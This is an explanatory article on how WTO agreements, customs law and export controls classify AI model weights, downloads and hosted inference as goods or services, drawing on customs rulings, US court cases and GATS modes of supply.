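# How Trade Law Classifies AI Model Weights and Hosted AI Models

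## What crosses a border when an AI model is traded

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Companies sell models abroad in two main forms. The customer either receives a copy of the model as a set of files or sends requests to a model that stays on the seller's machines. The main treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO) date from 1994, and no trade agreement since then settles how to classify either form. Officials and companies therefore have to fit AI models into categories that negotiators drew up for other things. The choice of category affects whether a government may tax a sale at the border, require a licence for it or forbid it.

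### Weights, inference and hosted access

The files a customer receives for a model consist mostly of its weights. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, defines model weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. During training, a computer runs the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough to use. One model can have several sets of weights, because the developer may keep snapshots from partway through training as well as versions trained further for a particular job. A contract to sell "the model" therefore has to specify which set the buyer gets.

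A user needs more than the weights to run a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists three other requirements: the tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens; a full description of the architecture, the plan for how the model combines its numbers; and enough code to run it all. These extras are small, and developers who release weights usually put them in the same folder.

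Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. For a chatbot, the tokenizer first turns the user's text into tokens. The computer then combines those tokens with the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights don't change during inference, but they must be in the memory of the machine that does the calculation. So a seller can send the weights to the customer's machine, or the customer can send text to a machine that already holds the weights.

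With hosted access, text crosses the border while the model stays on the provider's servers. The customer uses the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "hosted access" only for apps and lists API access separately, but the customer holds no weights in either arrangement. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. The customer then pays for custom weights but never receives them.

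An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are examples. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually inaccurate because the developer withholds the training code and data. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a developer can open a proprietary model later but cannot close one that is already open.

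### The size of a model and the size of an answer

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot trained the model to work with weights of roughly half a byte each, and the release on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, is 1.56 terabytes in 118 files. It fits on one ordinary hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

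A hosted answer is far smaller than the weights. The sample request in Moonshot's instructions caps the answer at 4,096 tokens, or about 16 kilobytes of English text at roughly four characters a token. An answer of that length is around a hundred-millionth of the size of the weights and costs about six cents at Moonshot's launch price of $15 per million output tokens. Inputs can be larger, since K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once, or about four megabytes of text.

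Someone can carry all of K3 through an airport on a drive, but they need a room full of hardware to use it at full scale. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the machines have to keep all of them available. Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do this kind of arithmetic. This hardware requirement is one good reason for customers to buy the model's answers instead of obtaining its files.

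### Four ways to sell a model abroad

Most of the ways a model reaches a foreign customer fall into four types of transaction. They differ in what crosses the border and in what the buyer has after the sale.

| Transaction | What crosses the border | What the buyer holds at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shipped on a drive | A physical object with the weights on it | The drive and a full copy of the weights |
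| Weights downloaded across a border | Data alone | A full copy of the weights |
| A question sent to a model hosted abroad | The question one way, the answer the other | The text of the answer |
| Weights installed in a foreign data centre to serve customers there | The weights, normally once per version | The text of the answers; the weights stay with whoever runs the data centre or rents space in it |

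A trained model can be carried across a border in luggage. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models there on advanced Nvidia chips. According to a passage of the Journal's report quoted on Slashdot, they split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of data, including model parameters. Nobody sold anything on that trip, so it is not a clean example of trade.

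A buyer who downloads the weights gets the same numbers without a physical object, and often pays nothing. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository lets anyone copy, run, modify and sell the weights free of charge. Its main commercial limit is that a firm that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the firm and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. A buyer of closed weights would normally pay for them and accept tighter terms, but would also end up with a complete copy that works whether or not the seller stays in business.

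A customer who sends a question to a hosted model receives the answer but not the model itself. The provider can change the model, raise the price or stop serving a country. A decision by the provider's government can also end access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how users of two Anthropic models lost access in June 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department.

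Running a model in a foreign data centre combines features of the other transactions. The weights cross the border first, usually as a download, and after that every question and answer can stay inside the customers' own country. Customers receive only text, as they would if the model ran abroad. The developer may keep the weights within its own corporate group by running the servers through a local subsidiary, or it may license them to an independent host. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so a developer that installs its weights abroad runs some risk that they will be stolen.

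One model can be sold in several of these ways within weeks. Moonshot opened K3 to hosted users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights by 27 July. In between, a foreign customer could buy only answers. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. From then on, a customer could buy answers from a host that had not built the model and might be in the customer's own country, in China or elsewhere. Anyone classifying "Kimi K3" under trade law therefore has to ask first which of these sales is involved.

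### Three bodies of law

Three bodies of law apply to these sales, and each binds different parties. One of them, the WTO agreements, binds governments. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, and a third agreement covers intellectual property. Together they limit what a member may do to trade with other members. If a member breaks the rules, other member governments can bring a complaint, but companies cannot.

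Each country's customs law sets the duty on whatever enters the country. The importer declares the article's value, its origin and its numbered heading in the country's tariff schedule, and customs officers use these to work out the duty. An importer can declare a drive that holds a model, but customs officers have nothing to inspect when a model is downloaded. WTO members also promised one another not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, from 1998 until the promise lapsed in March 2026.

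Export control law is also national law, but it mostly covers what leaves the country, and it determines which exports need a government licence. Licensing officials care mainly about what an item can do, who will receive it and where, so the files on a drive matter much more to them than the drive itself.

A single file can have several classifications at once because each group of officials looks for something different. Suppose a company flies the K3 weights to a customer on a drive. The customs officer has to find a tariff heading for a storage device with data on it. A trade lawyer preparing a WTO complaint would want to know whether the importing country's rules affect trade in goods or trade in services. An export licensing official in the country of departure would examine the weights themselves, and would do much the same if the company had sent them over a cable. None of these answers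 binds the other officials.

For years, the tariff on ordinary software has depended on how it is delivered. Krummenacher, a former WTO project officer, notes in *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* that a program bought and received online faces no tariff, while the same program on an imported computer effectively does, because the computer's customs value includes the value of the software. Krummenacher wrote this while the promise not to charge tariffs on electronic transmissions was still in force. That promise has since lapsed, but the lapse doesn't require any country to start charging.

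Private contracts also label AI models, but customs authorities have no duty to follow those labels. Moonshot's K3 licence defines "Software" to include the weights, and "Model as a Service" as giving others access to the model, for example through an API. These definitions govern the relationship between Moonshot and the people who use its files. They match the distinction between handing over weights and selling hosted access, so they may be useful as evidence of how the industry sees its products.

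### The duties of WTO members

Disputes over whether a government may restrict a foreign model mainly involve four WTO obligations. Most-favoured-nation treatment requires a member that gives an advantage to one country's products or service suppliers to give it to those of every other member. National treatment forbids a member to treat foreign products or suppliers worse than its own. The market access obligation in GATS rules out certain limits on foreign service suppliers, such as a cap on the number of suppliers in a sector or on the percentage of a company that foreigners may own. The ban on quantitative restrictions in Article XI of GATT forbids quotas and outright prohibitions on imports and exports of goods, leaving duties and taxes as governments' normal tools. All four obligations have exceptions, including one for national security.

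How strongly these duties apply depends on the classification. For goods, most-favoured-nation treatment and national treatment are general rules, set out in Articles I and III of GATT (WTO 1996). For services, most-favoured-nation treatment still applies broadly, apart from exemptions that members listed when they joined. But national treatment and market access bind a member only in the sectors it has chosen to open, as UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, explains. Each member lists those sectors, and any limits it wants to keep, in its GATS schedule.

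An outright ban on a foreign AI model faces different legal tests depending on whether the model is a good or a service, even if the wording of the ban is identical. If the model is a good, the ban breaches GATT Article XI unless the government can justify it under an exception. If the model is a service, a complaining government must first show that the country opened the relevant sector. If the country never did, the complaint has no basis in the market access rules.

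No known WTO ruling classifies an AI model. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, describes the classification of generative AI as unresolved and argues that a general "goods" label is untenable on both legal and strategic grounds. Krummenacher thought WTO case law gave some guidance on telling goods from services, but noted that the members' work programme on electronic commerce, which was supposed to settle the matter, was still under negotiation after 25 years. Uncertainty about classification does not exempt a country from the rules, though. Soprana, in a thesis at Bocconi University, concludes that an AI policy falls under GATS insofar as it affects trade in services, and that the classification of AI-powered services is one of several factors that influence how tightly the agreement constrains the government.

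## Weights as goods

GATT doesn't define the goods it covers. Anyone who wants to bring model weights under it has to argue from what goods are usually like and from how governments already treat similar things. The argument runs like this:

- A buyer can store weights and use them long after the developer finished making them.
- People can own, copy and sell weights.
- Customs officers already handle the same file when it arrives on a drive.
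- A different means of delivery doesn't make it a different thing.

If this argument is right, weights are goods whether they arrive on a drive or over a cable. It works well for weights that arrive in or on an object. For weights sent over a cable, it depends heavily on the claim that the method of delivery does not matter, and courts and agencies have split over that claim.

### Storing, owning and selling

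Model weights pass two tests for distinguishing goods from services, both described in Jha (2026), *Position of "Customs Duties on Electronic Transmission" within the World Trade Organization*. The economist Peter Hill counts things as goods if people can establish ownership rights over them. UNCTAD researchers proposed that an electronic transmission is a good if it is homogeneous, storable and transferable. A haircut, by contrast, cannot be stored or resold. Every copy of Kimi K3's 118 files is identical, and a firm can store a copy indefinitely on a disk or transfer it to another firm.

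These tests are too broad. A lawyer's emailed opinion is also a file that the client can store and forward, but few people would call legal advice a good. The text that a hosted model sends back would also pass. Storability therefore can't be enough, and the usual extra requirement is that a good must be tangible. Von Spankeren, in *Combinations of goods and services and their treatment under World Trade Organization law*, grants that people can save digital products on a disk and use them at any time, but still prefers to call them services, partly because including intangible products would weaken the settled meaning of "goods". The standard counterexample to the tangibility requirement is electricity, which nobody can hold but countries trade as a good.

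Copying is a bigger problem for the goods argument. Unlike someone who sells a lorry, a developer who sells weights keeps them and can sell them again. Publishers also keep the text of the books they sell, but each buyer receives a separate physical object, and nobody doubts that a printed book is a good. Downloading weights instead writes a new copy to the customer's own disk, so the seller has supplied information and permission to use it.

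That permission usually takes the form of a licence, which is not normally a sale. Brouillard and Terwilliger, drawing on their experience in IBM's import compliance office, point out in *Importing software* that ownership of licensed software doesn't pass to the importer, so no sale occurs at import.

In *The Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (September 2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that supplying a copy of software for a fee with a perpetual licence is a sale of goods under the EU directive that protects commercial agents. Software Incubator had found customers for a program that Computer Associates delivered by download, and it claimed compensation under the directive when Computer Associates ended the arrangement. The English Court of Appeal ruled that software without a physical medium was not goods, and the UK Supreme Court then asked the EU court for an interpretation.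 The EU court defined goods as products that have a money value and can be the subject of commercial transactions, which includes software supplied on a disc or as a download. It treated the supply as a sale because it transfers ownership of the copy.

This reasoning would cover a customer who pays once for weights and may use them indefinitely. It wouldn't obviously cover a three-year licence, and it fits K3 badly because most users download the weights free. The judges were also interpreting a directive on the pay of commercial agents, and they had no reason to consider GATT. At the WTO, the EU has argued the opposite, that downloads are services. Jha quotes its position that members "never intended for the transmission of digitized data to be covered" by GATT.

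### What customs officers do with a drive

Customs officers classify imports with the Harmonized System, a numbered list of about 5,000 groups of products. More than 190 countries and economies use it for their tariffs, according to a World Customs Organization text in Weiler, Cho and colleagues (2016), *International and Regional Trade Law*. Heading 8523 covers discs, tapes, flash storage and other recording media, whether blank or recorded. A conventional hard disk drive usually goes under heading 8471 instead, with computers. In either case officers classify the carrier, so a drive has the same heading whether it holds model weights or photographs.

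Before 2007, recorded media had their own heading, 8524. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of software from Ireland* (1999) classified a firewall program under it. The heading covered the recorded medium, and the Harmonized System has never had a heading for software as such. A drive that passes through customs with model weights on it is therefore a good, but its passage doesn't prove that the weights are goods too.

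The distinction matters less under GATT than it might seem. Von Spankeren reads *Canada – Periodicals* (1997), a decision on magazines by the WTO's appeals tribunal, the Appellate Body, to mean that GATT applies when a physical good carries content and a government's measure applies to that good. A government that bans imports of drives containing foreign weights could hardly avoid GATT by arguing that it objects only to the weights. In *China – Audiovisuals* (2009), the Appellate Body held that goods remain goods even if the importer wants them only to provide a service. So a drive that a developer sends to a foreign data centre is a good when it arrives, even if customers there receive only the model's answers.

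Most storage media enter duty-free in countries that have joined the Information Technology Agreement. In March 1997, 40 countries with more than 92% of world trade in information technology products agreed to remove their import duties on them. Each country applies the zero rate to exports from all WTO members, including those outside the agreement. Conconi and Howse, in *Panel Report on EC–IT Products*, counted more than 70 signatories by 2011. A country outside the agreement may still charge a duty. A fixed duty per drive doesn't depend on the drive's contents, but a percentage duty requires customs officers to decide what the drive is worth.

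Customs officers normally value an import starting from the price the buyer paid. On 24 September 1984, the committee that oversaw GATT's customs valuation agreement adopted an exception for software, listed as Decision 4.1 in the World Customs Organization's *List of Decisions taken by the Committee on Customs Valuation*. The exception lets a country count only the cost of the carrier medium and ignore the data or instructions on it, as long as the importer can show the two values separately. Countries that choose to do this must notify the committee and treat all members alike, under terms reproduced in the Government of Moldova's *Anexa nr.7*.

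The United States adopted the carrier-only method in 1985. U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied it in *Valuation of CD-ROM subscription software* (2002), a ruling on discs that updated a tester for the electronics in Porsche cars. Porsche's American importer paid its German supplier an annual fee for the discs, and about 220 users received a new one nine to fifteen times a year. The agency ruled that the importer should declare only the value of the discs, although the dealers were paying for the data.

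Suppose a company imports a $500 drive that holds weights licensed for $50 million, and the country charges 10%:

| How officers value the shipment | Customs value | Duty at 10% | Duty at a zero rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drive alone, under Decision 4.1 | $500 | $50 | Nothing |
| The drive and the licence | $50,000,500 | $5,000,050 | Nothing |

WTO rules allow either valuation, so two countries with the same tariff could charge the same importer duties that differ by a factor of 100,000. If the tariff is zero, the importer owes no duty under either method, but a government may still use the customs value to calculate other border taxes.

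The $50 result may not apply to a modern drive, however. Decision 4.1 excludes integrated circuits, semiconductors and articles that contain them. A flash drive stores its data on chips, and a portable hard disk has chips on its controller board. Brouillard and Terwilliger note that customs authorities have traditionally seen such devices as hardware, not carriers. On a literal reading, a seller who wants the lower duty would have to put K3's 1.56 terabytes on media without chips, such as about 330 ordinary DVDs.

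Uruguay raised this problem at the WTO in May 2014 and asked the Committee on Customs Valuation to update the decision. Baker McKenzie's *WTO Committee on Customs Valuation looks to update decision on valuation* (2014) reports Uruguay's example, in which customs might value software at $5 on a CD-ROM and at $1,000 on a USB key.

Licensed weights are harder to value in countries that include the content's value when they calculate duty. Customs authorities normally use the sale price, but Brouillard and Terwilliger explain that a licence with monthly fees doesn't have one, so the importer may have to negotiate a value with each authority. Some countries also charge different duties on packaged software and software written for one customer. By analogy, they might charge a different duty on weights fine-tuned for a single bank than on the general model.

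### The same file without the drive

Supporters of the goods view argue that a country shouldn't treat a file differently because it came over a cable. American officials have considered this argument several times under different statutes.

In 1998 a small Pittsburgh company asked whether it would owe duty on software modules that it planned to buy from programmers in Eastern Europe or India and receive over the internet. U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled in *Internet; Importation; General Note 16(b), HTSUS* (1998) that the modules were "merchandise" and "goods" because the company would buy and sell them in the ordinary course of trade. It also found that receiving them over the internet was an importation, since a foreign product was entering the country and the means of delivery made no difference. But the company would owe no duty and wouldn't have to file a customs entry, because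 a general note to the US tariff schedule exempts "telecommunications transmissions", which it describes as "not goods subject to the provisions of the tariff schedule".

That phrase could mean either that transmissions are not goods or that they are goods to which the schedule does not apply. The 1998 ruling fits the second reading. U.S. Customs and Border Protection gave the question less attention in an earlier ruling, *The tariff classification of an electronically transmitted computer file, from Mongolia* (1993). A businessman in Sioux Falls wanted to receive a weekly newspaper from Ulaanbaatar as a computer file, print it locally and mail it to subscribers. The agency told him he could proceed without regard to any customs rule, citing a 1981 position that taxing or counting data transmissions across borders was outside its responsibility.

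The US Department of Labor then had to decide whether software needs a physical medium to be an "article". Computer Sciences Corporation had laid off information technology staff in East Hartford, Connecticut, in 2003 and moved some coding to India. Three of them applied for trade adjustment assistance, which gives training and income support to workers who lose their jobs to imports or to production moving abroad. The law covered workers who made articles. The Department accepted that the finished software was an article, because the company sold it on CD-ROMs and tapes. It did not accept that the code from India was one, which arrived electronically and went onto a physical medium only in Connecticut.

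In *Former Employees of Computer Sciences Corporation v. United States Secretary of Labor* (2005), the U.S. Court of International Trade sent the workers' benefits claim back to the Department of Labor for a proper investigation. The Department again said that the workers had made no article. In the court's second opinion (2006), Judge Nicholas Tsoucalas, sitting alone, held that the Trade Act doesn't require an article to be tangible. The Department then changed its policy to count software products that would be articles on a disc as articles "regardless of their method of transfer", and the judge approved the workers' benefits in the final judgment (2006). In a parallel case, the Department added that making an intangible article is different from providing a service.

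The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, reached the opposite result in a dispute over plastic teeth aligners. ClearCorrect's American company scanned models of patients' teeth and sent the scans to its sister company in Pakistan. The sister company worked out the final position of each tooth and the positions in between, then sent back a digital model for each step. The American company 3D-printed the models and moulded an aligner from each one. A competitor, Align Technology, complained to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports of articles that infringe American patents. The Commission decided that the transmitted models were articles and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them, with one commissioner, David Johanson, dissenting.

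The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision, two to one, in *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (2015). Chief Judge Sharon Prost held that "articles" in the Tariff Act of 1930 means "material things". She relied on dictionaries from the period and on the statute's remedies, which include seizing articles and refusing them entry at a port. Officials cannot do either to a data transmission. She added that the original tariff lists contained only material things and that later schedules left electricity outside the ordinary import rules.

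Judge Kathleen O'Malley agreed and added, as a separate reason, that Congress would have said so if it had wanted a trade agency to regulate data on the internet.

Judge Pauline Newman dissented. She pointed out that another section of the Tariff Act defines "article" to include any commodity, and that customs officials had called downloaded software merchandise since 1998. She also repeated the Commission's observation from an earlier case that it would be anomalous to stop software on a CD-ROM but let in the same software over a wire.

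In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. *ClearCorrect* doesn't depend on that practice, because the majority found the statute clear. A company that thinks a foreign developer's weights infringe its patents can therefore ask the Commission to block drives containing the weights at the border, but not downloads of them. It may still be able to sue in an ordinary federal court, an option the majority expressly left open.

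None of these decisions binds the WTO. Prost's reasoning is the most useful for GATT, since GATT's main tools also depend on a border where officials can stop and inspect things. Newman's objection is also strong, because the customer's disk holds identical files in both cases. Von Spankeren answers the neutrality argument by noting that customs already treats the same music differently on a cassette and on a CD. This answer is weak because cassettes and CDs are both goods, even if they face different duties, so the example doesn't show that the delivery method can stop a product from being a good.

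The practical problems are more persuasive. WTO slides from 2021 list what members would have to settle if goods rules applied to transmissions: which tariff ceilings apply, how to value software that has no carrier, where a file comes from, and whether it needs an import licence. If customs valued only the carrier, a download would have a customs value of zero. Separate rules for electronic transmissions determine whether governments may charge duties on downloads at all.

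### Weights inside a car or a robot

A robot shipped with its weights installed is plainly a good, so customs authorities can charge duty on it without deciding whether the weights themselves are goods. But the robot's customs value depends on when the weights were installed.

Decision 4.1 does not help the importer of a robot with preinstalled weights, since a robot is not a carrier medium. Brouillard and Terwilliger report that importers of hardware with preinstalled software have tried and failed to declare the software on a separate line, free of duty. Duty is charged on the value of preinstalled weights, as it is for software on an imported computer. Von Spankeren reasons that the software gives the machine more functions. If the owner installs the software after import, its value is not included.

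If a robot costs $30,000, of which $10,000 is for the weights, and the duty is 10%, the importer owes $3,000 when the robot arrives with the weights installed. If it arrives without them and downloads them from the manufacturer on first start, the importer owes $2,000, even though the customer ends up with the same working robot.

Von Spankeren offers a partial fix for software that is already on the machine but locked. The activation fee should count if the purchase terms require the buyer to pay it, or if the machine can't function without the software. A robot with locked weights meets the second condition, so the importer would owe the full $3,000. A robot shipped without weights is just as useless until they are installed, but von Spankeren's rule on later installation would exclude their value. A manufacturer who wants to lower the duty would therefore ship the robot without weights.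 A customs authority could reply that the robot and weights are one sale, and this argument is strongest where the buyer must pay for both and can't get the weights elsewhere.

*CBP Ruling Clarifies Price Paid or Payable* (Finn, 2026) describes an easier case, in which the software was an optional extra. In April 2026, US Customs and Border Protection ruled on imported cars with a cloud-based navigation service. It excluded the service's licence fees from the cars' customs value, partly because the importer paid them after importation, to an affiliate and the software providers instead of the carmaker. Its other reasons were that buyers could have the car without subscribing and used the service free for the first five or ten years.

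A self-driving model that the carmaker installs in every car and includes in the price has none of these features. The same car may also have a voice assistant that runs on a remote server and that the driver can cancel, and this assistant looks much more like the navigation service.

A robot's origin is even harder to settle than its value. The most common rules are based on a change in the product's tariff heading or on particular manufacturing steps, and von Spankeren notes that they generally don't count research, design and similar work. Under those rules, a robot's origin is the country where it was built, even if most of its value comes from weights that a company trained elsewhere.

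Under rules based on where value was added, training could count toward a robot's origin, but officials would have to decide how much of the training cost to assign to each robot. If training cost $100 million and the manufacturer sells 1,000 robots, each robot's share is $100,000. At a million robots, the share falls to $100. A robot's origin could therefore depend on how many robots the manufacturer sells, including sales of a later model.

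### Whether one label can cover generative AI

Most legal writing on this subject discusses AI as a whole rather than weights. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* finds a general goods label untenable and uses a services framework instead. It treats the choice of label as strategic, because the label affects how far countries' AI rules may differ.

The legal side of that position is easy to support. "Generative AI" includes hosted access, where the customer buys a model's answers. Neither a tariff heading nor a customs value fits that sale, because the rules on trade in goods cover objects crossing a border and hosted access involves no such object.

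Von Spankeren makes the best strategic argument against the goods label. GATT leaves governments little besides duties for regulating imports, and collecting duties on data is impractical. Officials would have to analyse enormous flows of data in real time, and an importer could bring in one copy and sell it from a local server. A country that accepted the label would lose the tools that GATT forbids, whereas under GATS it could still use them in sectors it has not opened.

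The best reply is to accept all of this and classify each sale separately, since generative AI does not need a single label. A drive of weights and a robot are already goods, and hosted access can be a service without changing that. The loss of policy tools is a reason for governments to negotiate a new rule, but it is poor evidence of what "goods" meant to the negotiators of 1994. Von Spankeren concedes that GATT has an advantage for software in particular, because it comes with binding agreements on technical standards and subsidies, which limit disguised protectionism. GATS has hardly any such rules.

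This reply is enough for weights that arrive in or on an object. A government that wanted GATT to protect its companies' downloads would still have to persuade a WTO panel that electronic delivery makes no difference. US customs officials accepted that argument in 1998, but the Federal Circuit rejected it in 2015.

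## Inference and model licensing as services

A customer who queries a hosted model receives no physical object, so GATT has almost nothing to apply to. GATS, the other candidate, doesn't define "service" but covers every service in every sector, except those a government supplies neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers.

GATS clearly covers a paid subscription to a hosted model. The case for free chatbots is slightly less clear. The UN Statistics Division's *New issues requiring guidance in the Central Product Classification (CPC)* (2015), a list of problem cases that the WTO supplied, records doubts about search engines and social networks, which are free to users because advertisers pay. One view was that social networks are not commercial services. But the GATS exclusion is for government services, and a free chatbot competes with paid ones, so GATS should cover it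 too.

### The four modes of supply

GATS sorts trade in services by where the supplier and the customer are. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gives AI examples of all four "modes of supply":

- **Mode 1, cross-border supply.** The service crosses the border and the people stay at home. A company interprets for a client abroad with language software.
- **Mode 2, consumption abroad.** The customer uses the service in the supplier's country. A patient travels to a foreign hospital that reads scans with AI.
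- **Mode 3, commercial presence.** The supplier sets up a business in the customer's country. A bank offers AI-based services through its foreign branch.
- **Mode 4, presence of natural persons.** A person travels to do the work. A consultant flies in and uses AI software on the job.

Countries make their GATS promises separately for each mode, so a developer has to know which mode it is using as well as which sector it is in. The four test cases fall out roughly like this:

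| Test case | Likely mode |
|---|---|
| Weights shipped on a drive | The drive is a good; any service recorded on it would be mode 1 |
| Weights downloaded across a border | Mode 1, if the download is a service at all |
| A question sent to a model hosted abroad | Mode 1, with an argument for mode 2 |
| Weights installed in a foreign data centre to serve customers there | Mode 3 if the developer has a business there |

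The entry for the drive has official support. In 2001, WTO members adopted guidelines for recording their commitments, which use a computer diskette as an example of a service embodied in an exported good and class its supply as mode 1. A drive of model weights can therefore be a good and carry a service at the same time.

When a model runs in a data centre in the customer's country, the classification depends on who operates the servers. A developer with a local subsidiary has a commercial presence. A developer that only rents rack space and operates the servers remotely may not have one, because GATS requires a business or professional establishment. Its sales don't fit any mode well, because the supplier is abroad, as in mode 1, but neither the question nor the answer crosses the border. If an independent local company hosts the weights, that company is the supplier, and the developer's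 licence to it is international trade but its sales to local customers are not.

AI may also move trade between modes. Soprana points out that a company with good interpreting software no longer needs to send interpreters abroad, which turns mode 4 trade into mode 1. Poorer countries have spent years asking for more access under mode 4, and their negotiating partners could lose interest while poorer countries' workers still depend on that access. Mode 4 covers only human beings, so a robot sent abroad to do a job has no mode of its own. Some economists have proposed a "mode 5" for services built into goods.

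### Why a hosted query is usually mode 1

The main authority is *US – Gambling* (2005), in which Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws shut its online casinos out of the US market. The panel, the WTO's first-instance tribunal, held that mode 1 covers every means of delivery, including mail, telephone and the internet. A country that opens a sector in mode 1 therefore opens it to online suppliers, unless its commitments exclude them. Querying a hosted model is very similar to betting at an online casino, because the customer is at home, the supplier's machines are abroad, and the result arrives over the internet.

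The panel relied on the principle of technological neutrality, under which a GATS commitment applies regardless of the technology a supplier uses. The principle is less firmly established than its frequent use suggests. The phrase does not appear in GATS, and Soprana traces it to a 1997 note by the chairman of the WTO's telecommunications negotiations. The panel said only that the principle "seems to be largely shared among WTO members". *Data-Driven Platform as Service* notes that the United States appealed on other points, so the Appellate Body never reviewed the panel's finding about delivery.

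There is a reasonable argument for mode 2, since all the computing happens on the provider's machines and the customer could be said to consume the service there. The 2001 guidelines also count a sale as consumption abroad when only the customer's property leaves the country, as when a shipowner sends a ship to a foreign yard for repair. A bank that uploads its records to fine-tune a hosted model is somewhat like the shipowner, especially since the resulting weights stay abroad.

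The argument is weaker when a user asks a hosted model an ordinary question. The guidelines look at where the supplier and the customer are when the service is delivered, and the customer reading the answer is at home. GATS also defines "supply" to include production and delivery. An answer produced on a server in Virginia and delivered in Lyon therefore crosses from one country into another, as mode 1 requires. If the user takes the same laptop and subscription to Virginia, mode 2 may apply.

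The difference between modes matters when a country has opened a sector in one mode but not the other. Countries have generally made their most open commitments in mode 2, since few want to stop their citizens from buying services while abroad. Their mode 1 commitments were also fairly open. *Data-Driven Platform as Service* reports that about 30% of members' market access commitments in mode 1 have no limits, compared with 15% in mode 3. Negotiators in the early 1990s thought cross-border trade was irrelevant to most services, so they saw little risk in unlimited commitments.

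### How to read a schedule

Each member's GATS schedule is a table that lists, for each sector it names and each of the four modes, the limits the country keeps on market access and national treatment. The usual entries are "None", which means a full commitment with no limits, and "Unbound", which means no commitment.

Most WTO members took their sector names from W/120, a list that the secretariat of GATT, the WTO's predecessor, circulated in July 1991. It has 12 broad sectors and over 150 subsectors. Most subsectors carry a code from the 1991 provisional version of the Central Product Classification (CPC), which the United Nations drew up for statistics. These codes largely define what the subsectors cover, because the CPC includes notes on what each code contains. In the WTO staff paper *Covered or Not Covered*, Zhang (2015) quotes the Appellate Body's explanation in *US – Gambling* that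 a three-digit code includes all the four- and five-digit codes below it.

WTO members do not have to use W/120, the services classification list. The Appellate Body held that it is only a supplementary aid to interpretation, because the secretariat wrote it and the governments never adopted it as an agreement. A tribunal starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in a member's schedule and turns to W/120 if that leaves the meaning unclear. The tribunal then has to choose one entry, because the Appellate Body held that a specific service cannot fall within two sectors, since a country might have opened one and kept the other closed.

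### Where hosted AI fits in the CPC

The obvious home is division 84 of the provisional CPC, "Computer and related services", which has six groups:

| Code | What it covers | Possible AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 841 | Advice on installing hardware | Planning a cluster to run a model |
| 842 | Software implementation, including programming | Adapting a model for one client |
| 843 | Data processing | Hosted inference |
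| 844 | Database services | Searching a stored collection |
| 845 | Maintenance and repair of office machines | None in particular |
| 849 | Other computer services | Whatever the rest leave out |

Group 843 fits inference best. Soprana suggests its subclass for data processing and tabulation because an AI system processes large quantities of data to calculate probabilities, which is a fair description of how a model computes the next token. The group also includes time-sharing, an older business in which customers paid for time on someone else's computer, similar to how customers use an API. At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, so this classification would bring inference under existing commitments in those countries.

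W/120 complicates classification by listing group 843 under both computer services and telecommunications. Zhang reports that some members made different commitments under the two headings. Soprana argues that a model's essential character is calculation and that the network only carries the result. This seems right, since a hosted model uses telecommunications for delivery, as a mail-order shop uses the post.

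In January 2007, a group of WTO members tried to settle the scope of division 84 in a document usually called the Understanding. They said that newer offerings such as web hosting, data mining and grid computing "each consist of a combination of basic computer services functions", a line quoted in the UN Statistics Division's 2015 list. Grid computing spreads a calculation over many machines, as providers do when they run large models. On this reading, hosted inference is a new combination of old functions and stays in division 84. The members also excluded from the division any other service that a computer service merely makes possible, which matters for models that give professional advice. The Understanding records the view of the members that signed up to it and does not bind the others.

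#### Is inference a new service?

To escape its commitments, a government could argue that nobody sold anything like a modern chatbot when it made them. WTO members discussed "new services" in the 1990s and reached no conclusion. Zhang describes three approaches from a 1997 note: a service might be new because the CPC doesn't list it, because the technology for it did not exist, or because nobody foresaw it, even if the CPC's wording would cover it. Members still disagree. Soprana reports that the European Union and Australia see such services as new ways to deliver existing ones, whereas China has treated cloud computing as a new service.

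*China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), cited in the previous section as *China – Audiovisuals*, is the best guide. China had opened "sound recording distribution services" to joint ventures with foreign companies, but its rules kept those ventures out of online music. China argued that its commitment covered only physical recordings, because online music became an established business after it joined the WTO. The panel found that electronic distribution was already feasible and a commercial reality before China joined.

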